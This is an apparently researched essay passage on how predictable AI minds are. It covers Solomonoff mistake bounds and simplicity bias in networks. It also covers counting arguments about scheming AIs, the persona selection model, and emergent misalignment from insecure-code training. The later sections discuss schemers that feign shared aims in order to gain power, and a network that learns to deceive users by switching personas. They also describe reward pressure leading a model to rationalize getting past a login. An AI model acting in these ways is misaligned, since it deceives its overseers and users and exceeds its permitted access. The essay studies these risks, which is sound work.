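The argument from possible minds is strongest when it uses a finite collection. Suppose every program of exactly N bits has the same probability, as if each bit were chosen by a coin toss. This is a proper measure because there are only 2^N such programs. Yampolskiy's point about compression then applies to nearly all of them, and these are called incompressible. Only 2^(N−10) − 1 strings are more than ten bits shorter than these programs, so fewer than one program in 1,024 can be shortened by that much, and fewer than one in a billion by more than 30 bits.

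If N is a trillion, a full description of nearly any of these programs would fill about 125,000 books of a million characters each. This version of the argument does not depend on infinity, and it applies to typical programs as well as rare extreme ones. If AI minds were typical programs, nobody could summarize one completely.

However, the count concerns the text of a program, and a program with a complicated text can behave simply. Suppose a program starts with the instruction "answer yes to every question and ignore everything below", and a trillion random bits follow. Its behaviour is easy to predict, even though nobody could compress its text much. If the instruction takes 50 bits, about one program in a quadrillion starts with it. A behaviour that only a single trillion-bit program produces is far rarer, with a share of one in 2^(10^12).

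Very few random strings are minds. Most of the random programs that Hamkins and Miasnikov studied ran off the end of their tape. What is true of 99.9% of strings may be false of every mind, if minds are much rarer than one string in a thousand. For example, if only one N-bit string in 2^1000 were a mind, all the minds could fit among the strings that can be shortened by 900 bits. Minds might still be hard to compress, but we would have to study minds to find out.

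### More weight for shorter programs

Another choice is to give each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. These weights add up to no more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which a language can ensure by marking where each program ends. For example, if a language's only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Because the weights shrink as programs get longer, they can cover infinitely many programs.

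Coin tosses choose the program here, as in the fixed-length measure, but we now add up the weights of all the programs that behave alike. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, points out that feeding random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program, gives essentially these weights. Behaviours with a short program come up often, because any bits that follow the short program make no difference.

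Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, measured this effect in very small programs. They considered all 22^10 (about 26.6 trillion) Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols, starting on a blank tape, and recorded what each machine had written when it halted. They used symmetries to avoid running many of the machines and ran the rest for at most 500 steps, which still took 25 processors 18 days. The machines produced only 99,608 different strings.

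The smaller machines with four states show the same pattern. There are about 11 billion of them, and about 3 billion halt, according to Delahaye and Zenil's *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011). The halting machines produced 1,832 different strings, an average of more than a million machines per string.

Simple strings were the most common. Among the five-state machines, about one halting machine in 300 wrote 1011. The most frequent seven-bit strings were 0000000 and 1111111, and the least frequent included 1110100. So picking machines at random, with equal odds for each, produces some outputs much more often than others. By the coding theorem, the chance that a random program produces a given string is 2^−K, to within a constant factor, where K is the string's description length.

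The experiment shows that possible mechanisms can vary far less in what they do than their number suggests. But none of these machines is a mind, and whether trained networks have a similar simplicity bias is a separate question.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Once the candidates have weights, we can calculate how hard it is to predict one mind out of infinitely many. Suppose the mind is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and we watch it make a series of yes-or-no choices. We predict each choice using a method called weighted majority. First we work out what every remaining candidate would do, add up the weights for yes and for no, and predict the answer with more weight. Then we see what the mind does and eliminate every candidate that would have chosen differently.

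For example, suppose there are four candidates, and each one has its own way of responding to a series of offers:

- A accepts every offer (weight 1/2).
- B refuses every offer (weight 1/4).
- C accepts and refuses in turn, starting with an acceptance (weight 1/8).
- D refuses the first offer and accepts the rest (weight 1/8).

The mind we are watching is C. A and C would accept the first offer, and they have 5/8 of the weight, so we correctly predict that the mind will accept. We strike out B and D. For the second offer, A's weight of 1/2 beats C's 1/8, so we predict another acceptance. The mind refuses, and we strike out A. Only C is left, so we will make no mistakes after this one.

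We can also work out the most mistakes this method could ever make. The total weight starts at no more than 1. Whenever we are wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the side we chose, and we strike all of it out. After M mistakes, at most 2^−M is left. But we never strike out the mind we are watching, so its own weight, 2^−L, is always left. Therefore 2^−L can't be more than 2^−M, which means that

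M ≤ L

In the example, C's weight was 2^−3, so we could not have made more than three mistakes.

The proof also works for an infinite list. Suppose candidate number i has a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, adding up to 1. The millionth candidate then has a weight of about one in a trillion, slightly more than 2^−40. If it is the right one, weighted majority makes at most 39 mistakes, even though the list contains infinitely many other candidates. Hutter compares this with the simpler method of always trusting the first candidate that has not yet been wrong, which could make 999,999 mistakes before reaching the right one.

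If each candidate mind has a weight of 2^−length, where length is the number of bits in its program, a predictor using these weights makes at most 1,000 mistakes about a mind with a 1,000-bit program over that mind's whole life. Over a billion choices, that is an error rate of at most one in a million. Having infinitely many candidates does not prevent this accuracy.

The true mind does not have to be on the list, as long as something close to it is. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses the same starting weights but halves a candidate's weight for each error instead of removing the candidate. Each mistake we make then removes at least a quarter of the total weight. If a candidate with a starting weight of 2^−L is wrong about the mind m times, we are wrong at most about 2.4 × (L + m) times.

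Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory in the 1960s, proved a more general bound in 1978. It covers minds whose choices are partly random, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities. Let μ(a | past) be the true probability that the mind will do a, given what has happened so far. Let M(a | past) be the forecast we get by combining all programs with weights of 2^−length. Then

Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | past) − μ(a | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

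The left side sums the squared forecast errors over every act a and every choice t, and E averages over the ways events could go. On the right, K(μ) is the description length of the mind's probabilities, ln 2 is about 0.69, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on the mind.

If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693 plus the constant. A yes-or-no forecast that is wrong by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to it. Leaving the constant aside, forecasts can be that far off at most about 35,000 times on average, even if the mind makes trillions of choices. Rathmanner and Hutter add in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the forecasts eventually become accurate for the whole future as well as for the next act.

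### What the bound leaves open

A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen or how much harm they do. If a mind deals honestly a million times and then steals, failing to predict the theft counts as one mistake.

The ideal predictor is also uncomputable. To add up the weights, we would have to know which programs will ever give an answer, which would require solving the halting problem, so any real predictor is an approximation. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error this can add. Suppose a predictor falls short of the ideal by η bits on average. If we average over minds according to their prior weights, the extra squared error is at most 0.69η. But for a single mind with description length K, it can be of the order of η × 2^K. If η is one millionth and K is 40, that is about a million.

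The error can be so large because an approximate predictor may fail badly in rare cases. Suppose the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability to a mind's first few acts. An approximate predictor could be perfect except that, after those acts, it guesses at random for a long time. This hardly affects its average performance, because those acts almost never occur, but it always fails on that mind. This supports a weaker form of the sceptic's view, that a predictor with an excellent record may do very badly on a strange mind. Li and Teng also offer a partial remedy. If 1% of the training data comes from some family of unusual minds, the guarantee for that family depends on the 1%, however rare the family was before.

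The weights also depend on the programming language. A language with a one-word command for some strange mind would give that mind a high weight. A mind's description lengths in two languages can differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, changing the language can change the limit on mistakes by up to 10,000. That difference hardly matters over billions of choices, but Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences of observations can be arbitrary. Soler-Toscano and colleagues found that the four-state and five-state machines gave very similar frequencies for short strings, which is mildly reassuring, though both sets use the same kind of machine.

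The most serious practical problem is the size of the limit, which is a trillion mistakes for a mind that takes a trillion bits to describe. If that mind made one choice every second, we could be wrong every time for nearly 32,000 years without exceeding the limit. We can't expect other weights to do much better. Hutter notes that for most minds the number of errors has to be roughly proportional to the description length.

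But the relevant length is that of the shortest description of the mind's behaviour, given what we already know. Bits that never affect its choices don't count. Whether a large mind is predictable therefore depends heavily on how much of it is new to us. If we have an exact copy of the mind and know its circumstances, we need no further bits and will make no mistakes. If we have a copy from last year, and a million bits are enough to describe what has changed, the limit falls from a trillion to about a million. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives similar bounds for the errors that remain after we have observed part of a sequence.

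### When prediction really is hopeless

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that no method does better than any other when we average evenly over all possible problems. For prediction, averaging evenly means giving every possible sequence of behaviour the same probability, and with those probabilities no method predicts better than random guessing.

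Suppose a mind will make 20 yes-or-no choices, and we give each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences the same weight, 2^−20. After we have watched the first ten choices, 1,024 sequences still fit, and in exactly 512 of them the next choice is yes. This is true whatever the first ten choices were, so every method of prediction is right half the time on average. The mistake bound doesn't help either, because with these weights it allows 20 mistakes in 20 choices.

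Prediction is hopeless in this example because we assume that past behaviour is no evidence about future behaviour, not because the possible minds are infinite in number. If we applied the same measure to a neighbour who has said good morning every day for ten years, we would have to give even odds that she will say it tomorrow.

The measure also conflicts with the idea that minds are programs. An even measure does exist for endless sequences of choices, because they can't all be put in a numbered list, so the proof about lotteries doesn't apply. But this measure gives each sequence probability zero, and since deterministic programs can be put in a numbered list, all their behaviours together also have probability zero. Anyone who uses this measure to argue that a deterministic AI is unpredictable has already assumed that no deterministic program could produce its behaviour. Hutter avoids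 the problem by choosing random programs instead of random behaviours, which makes regular behaviour much more likely.

### Weights from how minds arise

A third way to weigh minds is by how likely the processes that make minds are to produce them. *counting arguments in ai safety* explains the need for this with an old puzzle about circles. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. An equilateral triangle sits inside the circle, with its corners on the edge. How likely is a random chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

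If we choose the two ends of the chord at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle, the answer is 1/4. The circle gives us no reason to prefer one of these answers, so we need to know how someone will draw the chord.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a similar objection to an argument about scheming AIs, which pretend to share their makers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because many different goals could lead an AI to scheme. The researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed this argument but did not endorse it in this simple form. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks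 only ever memorize their training examples, because far more possible networks do that than learn something general. Networks do generalize, so it must be wrong to count every possible network equally. This is a good reason to reject the simple count, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely.

The choice of measure also changes what Ziesche and Yampolskiy's claim means. If all programs of one length are equally likely, the claim depends on which of those programs are minds, which nobody knows. If shorter programs get more weight, it depends largely on the lengths of the shortest programs for bright and dull minds. If the weights come from how minds arise, it depends on evolution and on what laboratories build, so it could be false now and become true later.

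Weights of this last kind can also greatly lower the limit on mistakes. Suppose we have all the code and data that a company used to train an AI. Suppose too that everything random in the training, such as the network's starting values, came from a single 64-bit number called a seed. Then the training could have produced at most 2^64 different systems (about 18 quintillion), each with a weight of at least 2^−64. With unlimited computing power, we could predict the system's yes-or-no choices with at most 64 mistakes, even if it had a trillion parameters.

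In this example, all the information in the trillion parameters comes from the code, the data and those 64 bits. Nobody could repeat the training 18 quintillion times, and in practice chips would introduce more randomness by adding numbers in slightly different orders. The practical question is how much people can learn about the system from its code and data without repeating the training.

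## Narrow the range by how AI systems are trained

A network's parameters determine how it responds to every input. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and some behaviours have far more settings than others. So even before training, a network with random parameters is much more likely to behave in some ways than in others.

### From parameters to behaviour

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this in a very small network in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. The parameter-function map takes a complete list of parameters, θ, to the function the network computes with them, f_θ. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 binary answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions.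 The network had about 2,000 parameters and could express almost all of them.

They set the parameters at random up to 10 billion times, with no training, and counted how often each function appeared. If all the functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact some appeared again and again. When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed this law, in which r is a function's rank:

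P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

Since ln 2^128 is about 88.7, the top function has a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1%. That is nearly 4 × 10^36 times its share in a fair lottery. The second function has half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4, so the top million functions together have 14.4/88.7, or about 16%, of the probability.

The most probable 10^19 or so functions account for half of the probability. They make up only about one in 3 × 10^19 of all the functions, so the map strongly favours a tiny part of the possibilities. That part still contains far too many functions to predict which one a given network will compute.

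The law also goes well beyond what anyone observed. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of 10 billion can't reveal much about functions rarer than one in 10 billion. According to the law, only about 110 million functions are more common than that, and together they have about a fifth of the probability. The rest is extrapolation, but a good fit for the most common functions is some indirect evidence for it, because the law has no adjustable numbers. Its one constant is set by requiring the probabilities of all 2^128 functions to add up to about 1.

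The frequent functions were simple. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers, so "always answer 0" counts as very simple. This tendency toward simple functions is called simplicity bias, and it resembles the result with the small Turing machines, where random programs mostly wrote simple strings. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 small photographs.

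### How strong the bias has to be

There are far fewer simple functions than complex ones, so a bias towards simplicity has to be enormous to make much difference. The number of functions with a description length of K bits grows roughly as 2^K, which gives about a million functions at 20 bits and about 10^30 at 100 bits. If each 20-bit function were 10^20 times as probable as each 100-bit function, the 100-bit functions would still be about 12,000 times as probable in total. The bias would have to reach 2^80, or about 10^24, to make the two groups equally probable.

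*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) tested whether the strength of the bias toward simple functions matters. It used a type of network whose bias weakens as the spread of its random starting parameters widens. With a narrow spread, the bias almost exactly offset the greater number of complex functions, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but most random networks produced complex functions.

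They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A simplicity bias helps only because the things people want networks to learn tend to have some structure.

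Training in this picture works like the elimination of candidates in the previous section, with training examples in place of observed choices. In symbols, a function f that fits the training set S has the probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. One could get this result by drawing random parameters until a network happened to fit the data, but that would take far too long. Real training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error.

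Mingard and colleagues found that, to a first approximation, gradient descent arrives at the same functions as random drawing, with similar probabilities. They cite an earlier study that found this for many data sets and network designs. In these tests, gradient descent mainly speeds up the search and adds little bias of its own toward particular functions. The remaining differences can still matter in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention that changing the variant of gradient descent can alter accuracy on new examples by up to a few percentage points.

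These results come from networks that sort inputs into classes. Nobody can run the same comparison for a chatbot, because it is infeasible to draw trillion-parameter networks at random until one can speak French. Reinforcement learning may also differ, because the system's actions affect which situations it learns from next.

### What to count when counting goals

The argument that training will probably produce scheming AIs is based on counting goals instead of functions. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a developer who rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that collects coins for their own sake has to want something very close to gold coins. But an AI that wants paperclips, staples or universal happiness might collect them too, if it expects that doing well in training will help it gain power later. Carlsmith uses the term "strict counting argument" for the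 inference that scheming is likely because more possible goals lead to it.

Carlsmith hesitates to accept the counting argument because it may neglect the power of selection. Hardly any arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories still make cars. He imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to cancel those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. The arithmetic is right, but the steps cancel the odds only if training affects schemers differently from other AIs. Two AIs that always give the same answers at the same speed earn the same rewards. Carlsmith mainly hopes that schemers would do slightly worse because they have to spend some effort on plotting.

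He gives more weight to what he calls a hazy counting argument. Scheming could arise in many ways, and nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid them all, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

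Addition illustrates their objection that the same reasoning implies networks would memorize and never generalize. There are 100 million ways to pair two whole numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has about 430 million digits. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. Counting only the functions that fit all 992 shortens that number by just 4,300 digits or so, and almost all of the remaining functions get nearly every other sum wrong. Yet the network learned to solve addition problems it hadn't seen.

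Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to get nearly all the training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. The settings of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training passes near many bad networks without ending up at one.

Commenters on the essay replied that the addition example wrongly counts functions, when training searches through parameter settings. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones. In the seven-input network, the most frequent function is one of 3.4 × 10^38 possible functions, but about 1.1% of the random settings produced it. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalize, as they do. One commenter also argued that counting settings and favouring simplicity are equivalent, as they are for random programs.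 By that reasoning, scheming could still be likely, since "have some goal or other" is shorter to specify than "be helpful". Another commenter asked what the counting adds once the weights determine the result.

The reply shows that the example about addition doesn't refute counting arguments. But applying the reply to scheming requires knowing what share of the settings that do well in training belongs to schemers, and no one in this dispute has measured that. Until someone does, the number of scheming goals is a reason to look for schemers but a poor basis for estimating how likely they are.

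An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), which one of the commenters cites, suggests how training can settle an ambiguity. They trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When they put the coin in random places in about one level in fifty, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. However, this AI was far too simple to scheme, and one that wanted to appear to care about coins would also pass the altered levels.

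*counting arguments in ai safety* gives a similar example from biology. It supposes that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. But intelligent animals with legs are common, because evolution selected for legs. It adds that we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that selects as reliably for AIs that won't kill us.

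### Do minds lie near a low-dimensional surface?

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope expects AI systems to fill only a small part of the space of possible minds, just as real-world data usually fills very little of the space available to it. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 dots takes 10,000 numbers to describe, so it's a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. But if someone photographs a mug on a turntable, only the angle changes from one picture to the next, so all the pictures lie along a single curve. Pope expects that real minds likewise lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space.

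One reply is that this is compatible with Yudkowsky's picture. Suppose minds can vary in 40 ways, and humans vary in only 3 of them. If each has ten possible values, humans cover 1,000 of the 10^40 combinations. Minds would then lie on a surface with only 40 dimensions, very few compared with a trillion parameters, but humans would still occupy a tiny part of it. Minds that differ in only a few independent ways can still be far apart, just as two people on the same road can be a thousand miles apart.

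Pope's case therefore depends on his other claim, that training data shapes a mind more than the network's design or the training method does. If so, systems that learn mostly from human writing should end up fairly near humans on the surface, at least in the ways that the writing reflects. For example, people write much more about what they think is fair than about how they balance on a bicycle.

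### Characters learned from human text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work on Anthropic's Claude models, give a more detailed account of what AI systems inherit from human text in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a network in pretraining has to predict text by and about many different people, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including fictional ones. For instance, to continue a story about a man who wants the same job as his friend, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly deal with this character.

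According to the model, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code without being asked to. The language model also began to talk about harming humans and taking over the world, though neither had any obvious connection with code. The model's explanation is that a person who quietly puts security holes in someone else's software is more likely than most people to be malicious.

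An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence can add up. Suppose a network starts with these weights for what the Assistant is like, and these chances that each character would write insecure code unasked:

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of insecure code | Weight after one example | Weight after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 26% | 0.02% |
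| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 12% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 88% |

Each character's new weight is its old weight times the chance that it would write insecure code, rescaled so that the three weights add up to 100%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would probably provide it, so the example would hardly change the weights. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples prevents the wider misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues think the claim that all post-training is reweighting of this kind is somewhat too strong, because some of what a network learns in post-training is new.

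In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity inside the network that most strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour. They call it a toxic persona feature, and according to Marks and colleagues, it also appears when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues also restored good behaviour by training the network on a few hundred harmless examples. So little training would be more likely to undo the damage if the network had only moved from one familiar character to another than if it had built a malicious mind from nothing.

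Marks and colleagues also cite studies that compare networks before and after post-training. Most representations carry over, and in one study fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained network. But Marks and colleagues warn that inherited representations may be easier for people to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are.

An AI that inherits human characters can still be dangerous, because human writing includes many villains and murderous robots. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, which is familiar from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues doubt that anything in post-training rewarded this. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which are at least recognizable.

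Language models make some mistakes that don't look human. They have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one called "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then correct in the same answer. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to those of a novelist whose character misstates the boiling point of water because the novelist doesn't know it. The novelist is still trying to write a believable character. This explanation is plausible, but it could be used to explain away almost any odd behaviour. A fairer test is whether the oddities fade as the networks become more capable, and whether any of them serve a purpose the character doesn't have.

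### An agent behind the character

The main rival view is that the network itself is an agent with its own goals and only plays the Assistant. Its supporters picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If they are right, someone could understand the Assistant perfectly and still fail to predict the system, because the agent behind it might stop playing the character. The view at the other extreme is that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

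Neural networks can become agents without imitating anyone. Some have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random starting parameters, without copying human games. But a language model has already learned many characters that can pursue goals, and Marks and colleagues expect further training to reuse them. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

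They report evidence on both sides. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. The network behaved much like one that had only been pretrained, whereas a hidden agent with steady goals might have shown itself there.

In the other test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises it one task if a coin lands heads and another if the coin lands tails, and had the model continue the user's words. When heads led to a dice problem and tails to a plan to poison a city's water, the network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the network before post-training usually favoured neither result by much. So the Assistant's preferences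 affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. An agent behind the mask would explain this, but so would traits of the Assistant leaking into the other characters that the network simulates.

There are also possibilities in between. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system as a whole would still be deceiving its users, but studying either character for signs of dishonesty would not reveal it, because Bob would be telling the truth and Alice would never be asked.

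Even a hidden agent may be intelligible. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an AI's goals can differ from what humans intended and still be describable in human terms. If a network had a hidden goal of getting as many users as possible to come back the next day, that goal would be easy to state, even if it was hard to detect.

### When later training bends the inheritance

Pachocki doubts that an inherited character can withstand enough further training. He argues that a model whose thoughts seem well-intentioned can learn to bend them as needed if developers train it hard to achieve very difficult objectives. For example, a model that thinks "I should respect the owner's wishes" might learn to continue "and the owner would surely want me to get past this login". It would still sound conscientious, but the reward would be determining its conclusion. Pachocki believes that recent cybersecurity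 incidents involving another company's model probably included this sort of behaviour.

People reason like this too, so the bending need not make a model sound alien. It would make the model's stated principles less useful for predicting what it will do, and the rewards it received more useful.

Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could weaken their model. They also report that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that, in their experience, the model's predictions did not get worse. This is an informal impression from researchers who find the model useful. They published it in February 2026, about six months before Pachocki's essay, so it doesn't cover the systems that came later.

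Karpathy traces the features of language models to imitation, rewards and user approval. Evolution, by contrast, gave animals bodies to protect, rivals to outdo and groups to belong to, so they have strong drives for survival, status and power. In an October 2025 interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy calls language models ghosts rather than animals and says they begin at a different point in the space of intelligences, though developers could make them somewhat more like animals.

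Karpathy also uses these pressures to explain why language models' abilities are uneven. An animal that fails at one essential task may die, so evolution favors animals that are reasonably good at many things. A language model faces no comparable penalty for failing to count the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues regard this mistake as a limit on how well the network can play its character, and Karpathy's account suggests that the limit existed because nothing in training had made the skill essential. The two explanations are compatible here, but they lead to different predictions about what a chatbot would do if its commercial incentives conflicted with its character, for instance if flattery brought users back but the Assistant was supposed to be candid.

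### Signs that the inheritance is wearing off

Developers could study the effects of further training by saving copies of a system at several stages of post-training and giving them all the same tests. In one test, people would forecast what each copy will do in 100 unfamiliar situations. Some forecasters would know only the character the Assistant is supposed to have, and others would know only what the training rewarded. Suppose the first group gets 85 right for an early copy and 60 for a late one, while the second group improves from 60 to 85. That would be good evidence that the rewards were displacing the inherited character. If both groups got worse, the system would just be getting harder to predict.

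The same copies could be used to test the mechanism. If the inheritance is weakening, the share of representations that exist only after post-training should rise well above 1%, especially among those the system uses when pursuing goals, and turning a persona feature up or down should affect behaviour less. Asking for insecure code in the training examples might no longer prevent wider misbehaviour, because what the code implies about a character would matter less. A stronger and more consistent preference in tests like the coin toss would point to goals that don't belong to the Assistant alone.

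Marks and colleagues think the change is most likely where no human character is a useful starting point. Their examples are an AI that reads industrial sensors or genetic data, and one that directly runs hundreds of factories. Novels and web forums describe very few people who have done anything like that, so the network would have to learn more of the job from its rewards.

A system could also become less human because of its pretraining. Pretraining text includes more and more writing by and about earlier AI systems, and Marks and colleagues suggest that new models partly base the Assistant on those systems. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. A later model that seems unlike any human might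 therefore be accurately imitating the AI systems in its training text. To distinguish this from the effects of post-training, developers could train two networks in the same way, except that one's pretraining text would leave out writing by and about AI.

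## Compare systems that were trained separately

If training narrows the range of possible minds, systems that different teams train separately should be similar. Researchers have looked for this similarity in the systems' representations, behaviour and weights. Two systems can match in one of these and differ in the others.

### Which things a model puts close together

A network represents each item it processes, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists usually differ in length and the first number in one doesn't correspond to the first number in the other. But each network gives some pairs of items more similar lists than other pairs, and they can compare those patterns of similarity between networks.

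One measure is nearest-neighbour agreement. For each of n items, we find its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and work out what fraction of them the two models share. The score is the average over all the items:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) and B(i) are the sets of item i's neighbours in the two models, and the bars count how many neighbours are in both sets. Suppose each model represents five things by a single number each, and we look only at the one nearest neighbour, so k is 1:

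| | Cat | Dog | Banana | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Nearest in A | dog | cat | dog | truck | car |
| Position in B | 10 | 13 | 90 | 40 | 41 |
| Nearest in B | dog | cat | truck | truck | car |

The two models have the same nearest neighbour for every item except the banana, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The distances differ much more, but nearest-neighbour agreement doesn't measure them. In A, the banana is three times as far from the dog as the cat is, and in B it is about 26 times as far.

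We also need to know how high a score could occur by chance. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/4 here. But if we keep A fixed and shuffle the five names in B into all 120 possible orders, 10 of the orders score 0.8 or more. So with only five items, even 0.8 is weak evidence that the models have anything in common.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its correction

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one is trained on pictures and another on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

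In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. They showed that larger networks can score higher on some of the usual similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, which increases accidental similarity in measures that compare the whole pattern at once. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks allow 100 comparisons and two 100-layer networks allow 10,000, so the larger pair has many more chances of a lucky match.

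To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and found the score τ that at most 5% of the shuffles exceeded. This became the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative

In the example with five items, τ is itself 0.8, so the calibrated score is 0.

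After calibration, most of the evidence for convergence of the whole pattern disappeared. The correlation between one widely used global measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. The better models matched more closely in which items are neighbours, but they did not match in how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?: Structure over Geometry* (2026), compares relations and distances across the whole set of items as well as among close neighbours.

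These correlations show that agreement rises with ability, but they don't measure how much agreement there is. In the 2024 study, the best scores were only about 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. That is far above the roughly 1% expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differed. Some of this difference may be due to the captions, since a caption such as "the harbour in 1920" leaves out most of what is in the picture.

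Text models can match each other much more closely. Many of them turn a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. This is a bit like lining up two unlabelled maps of a country by the pattern of their towns.

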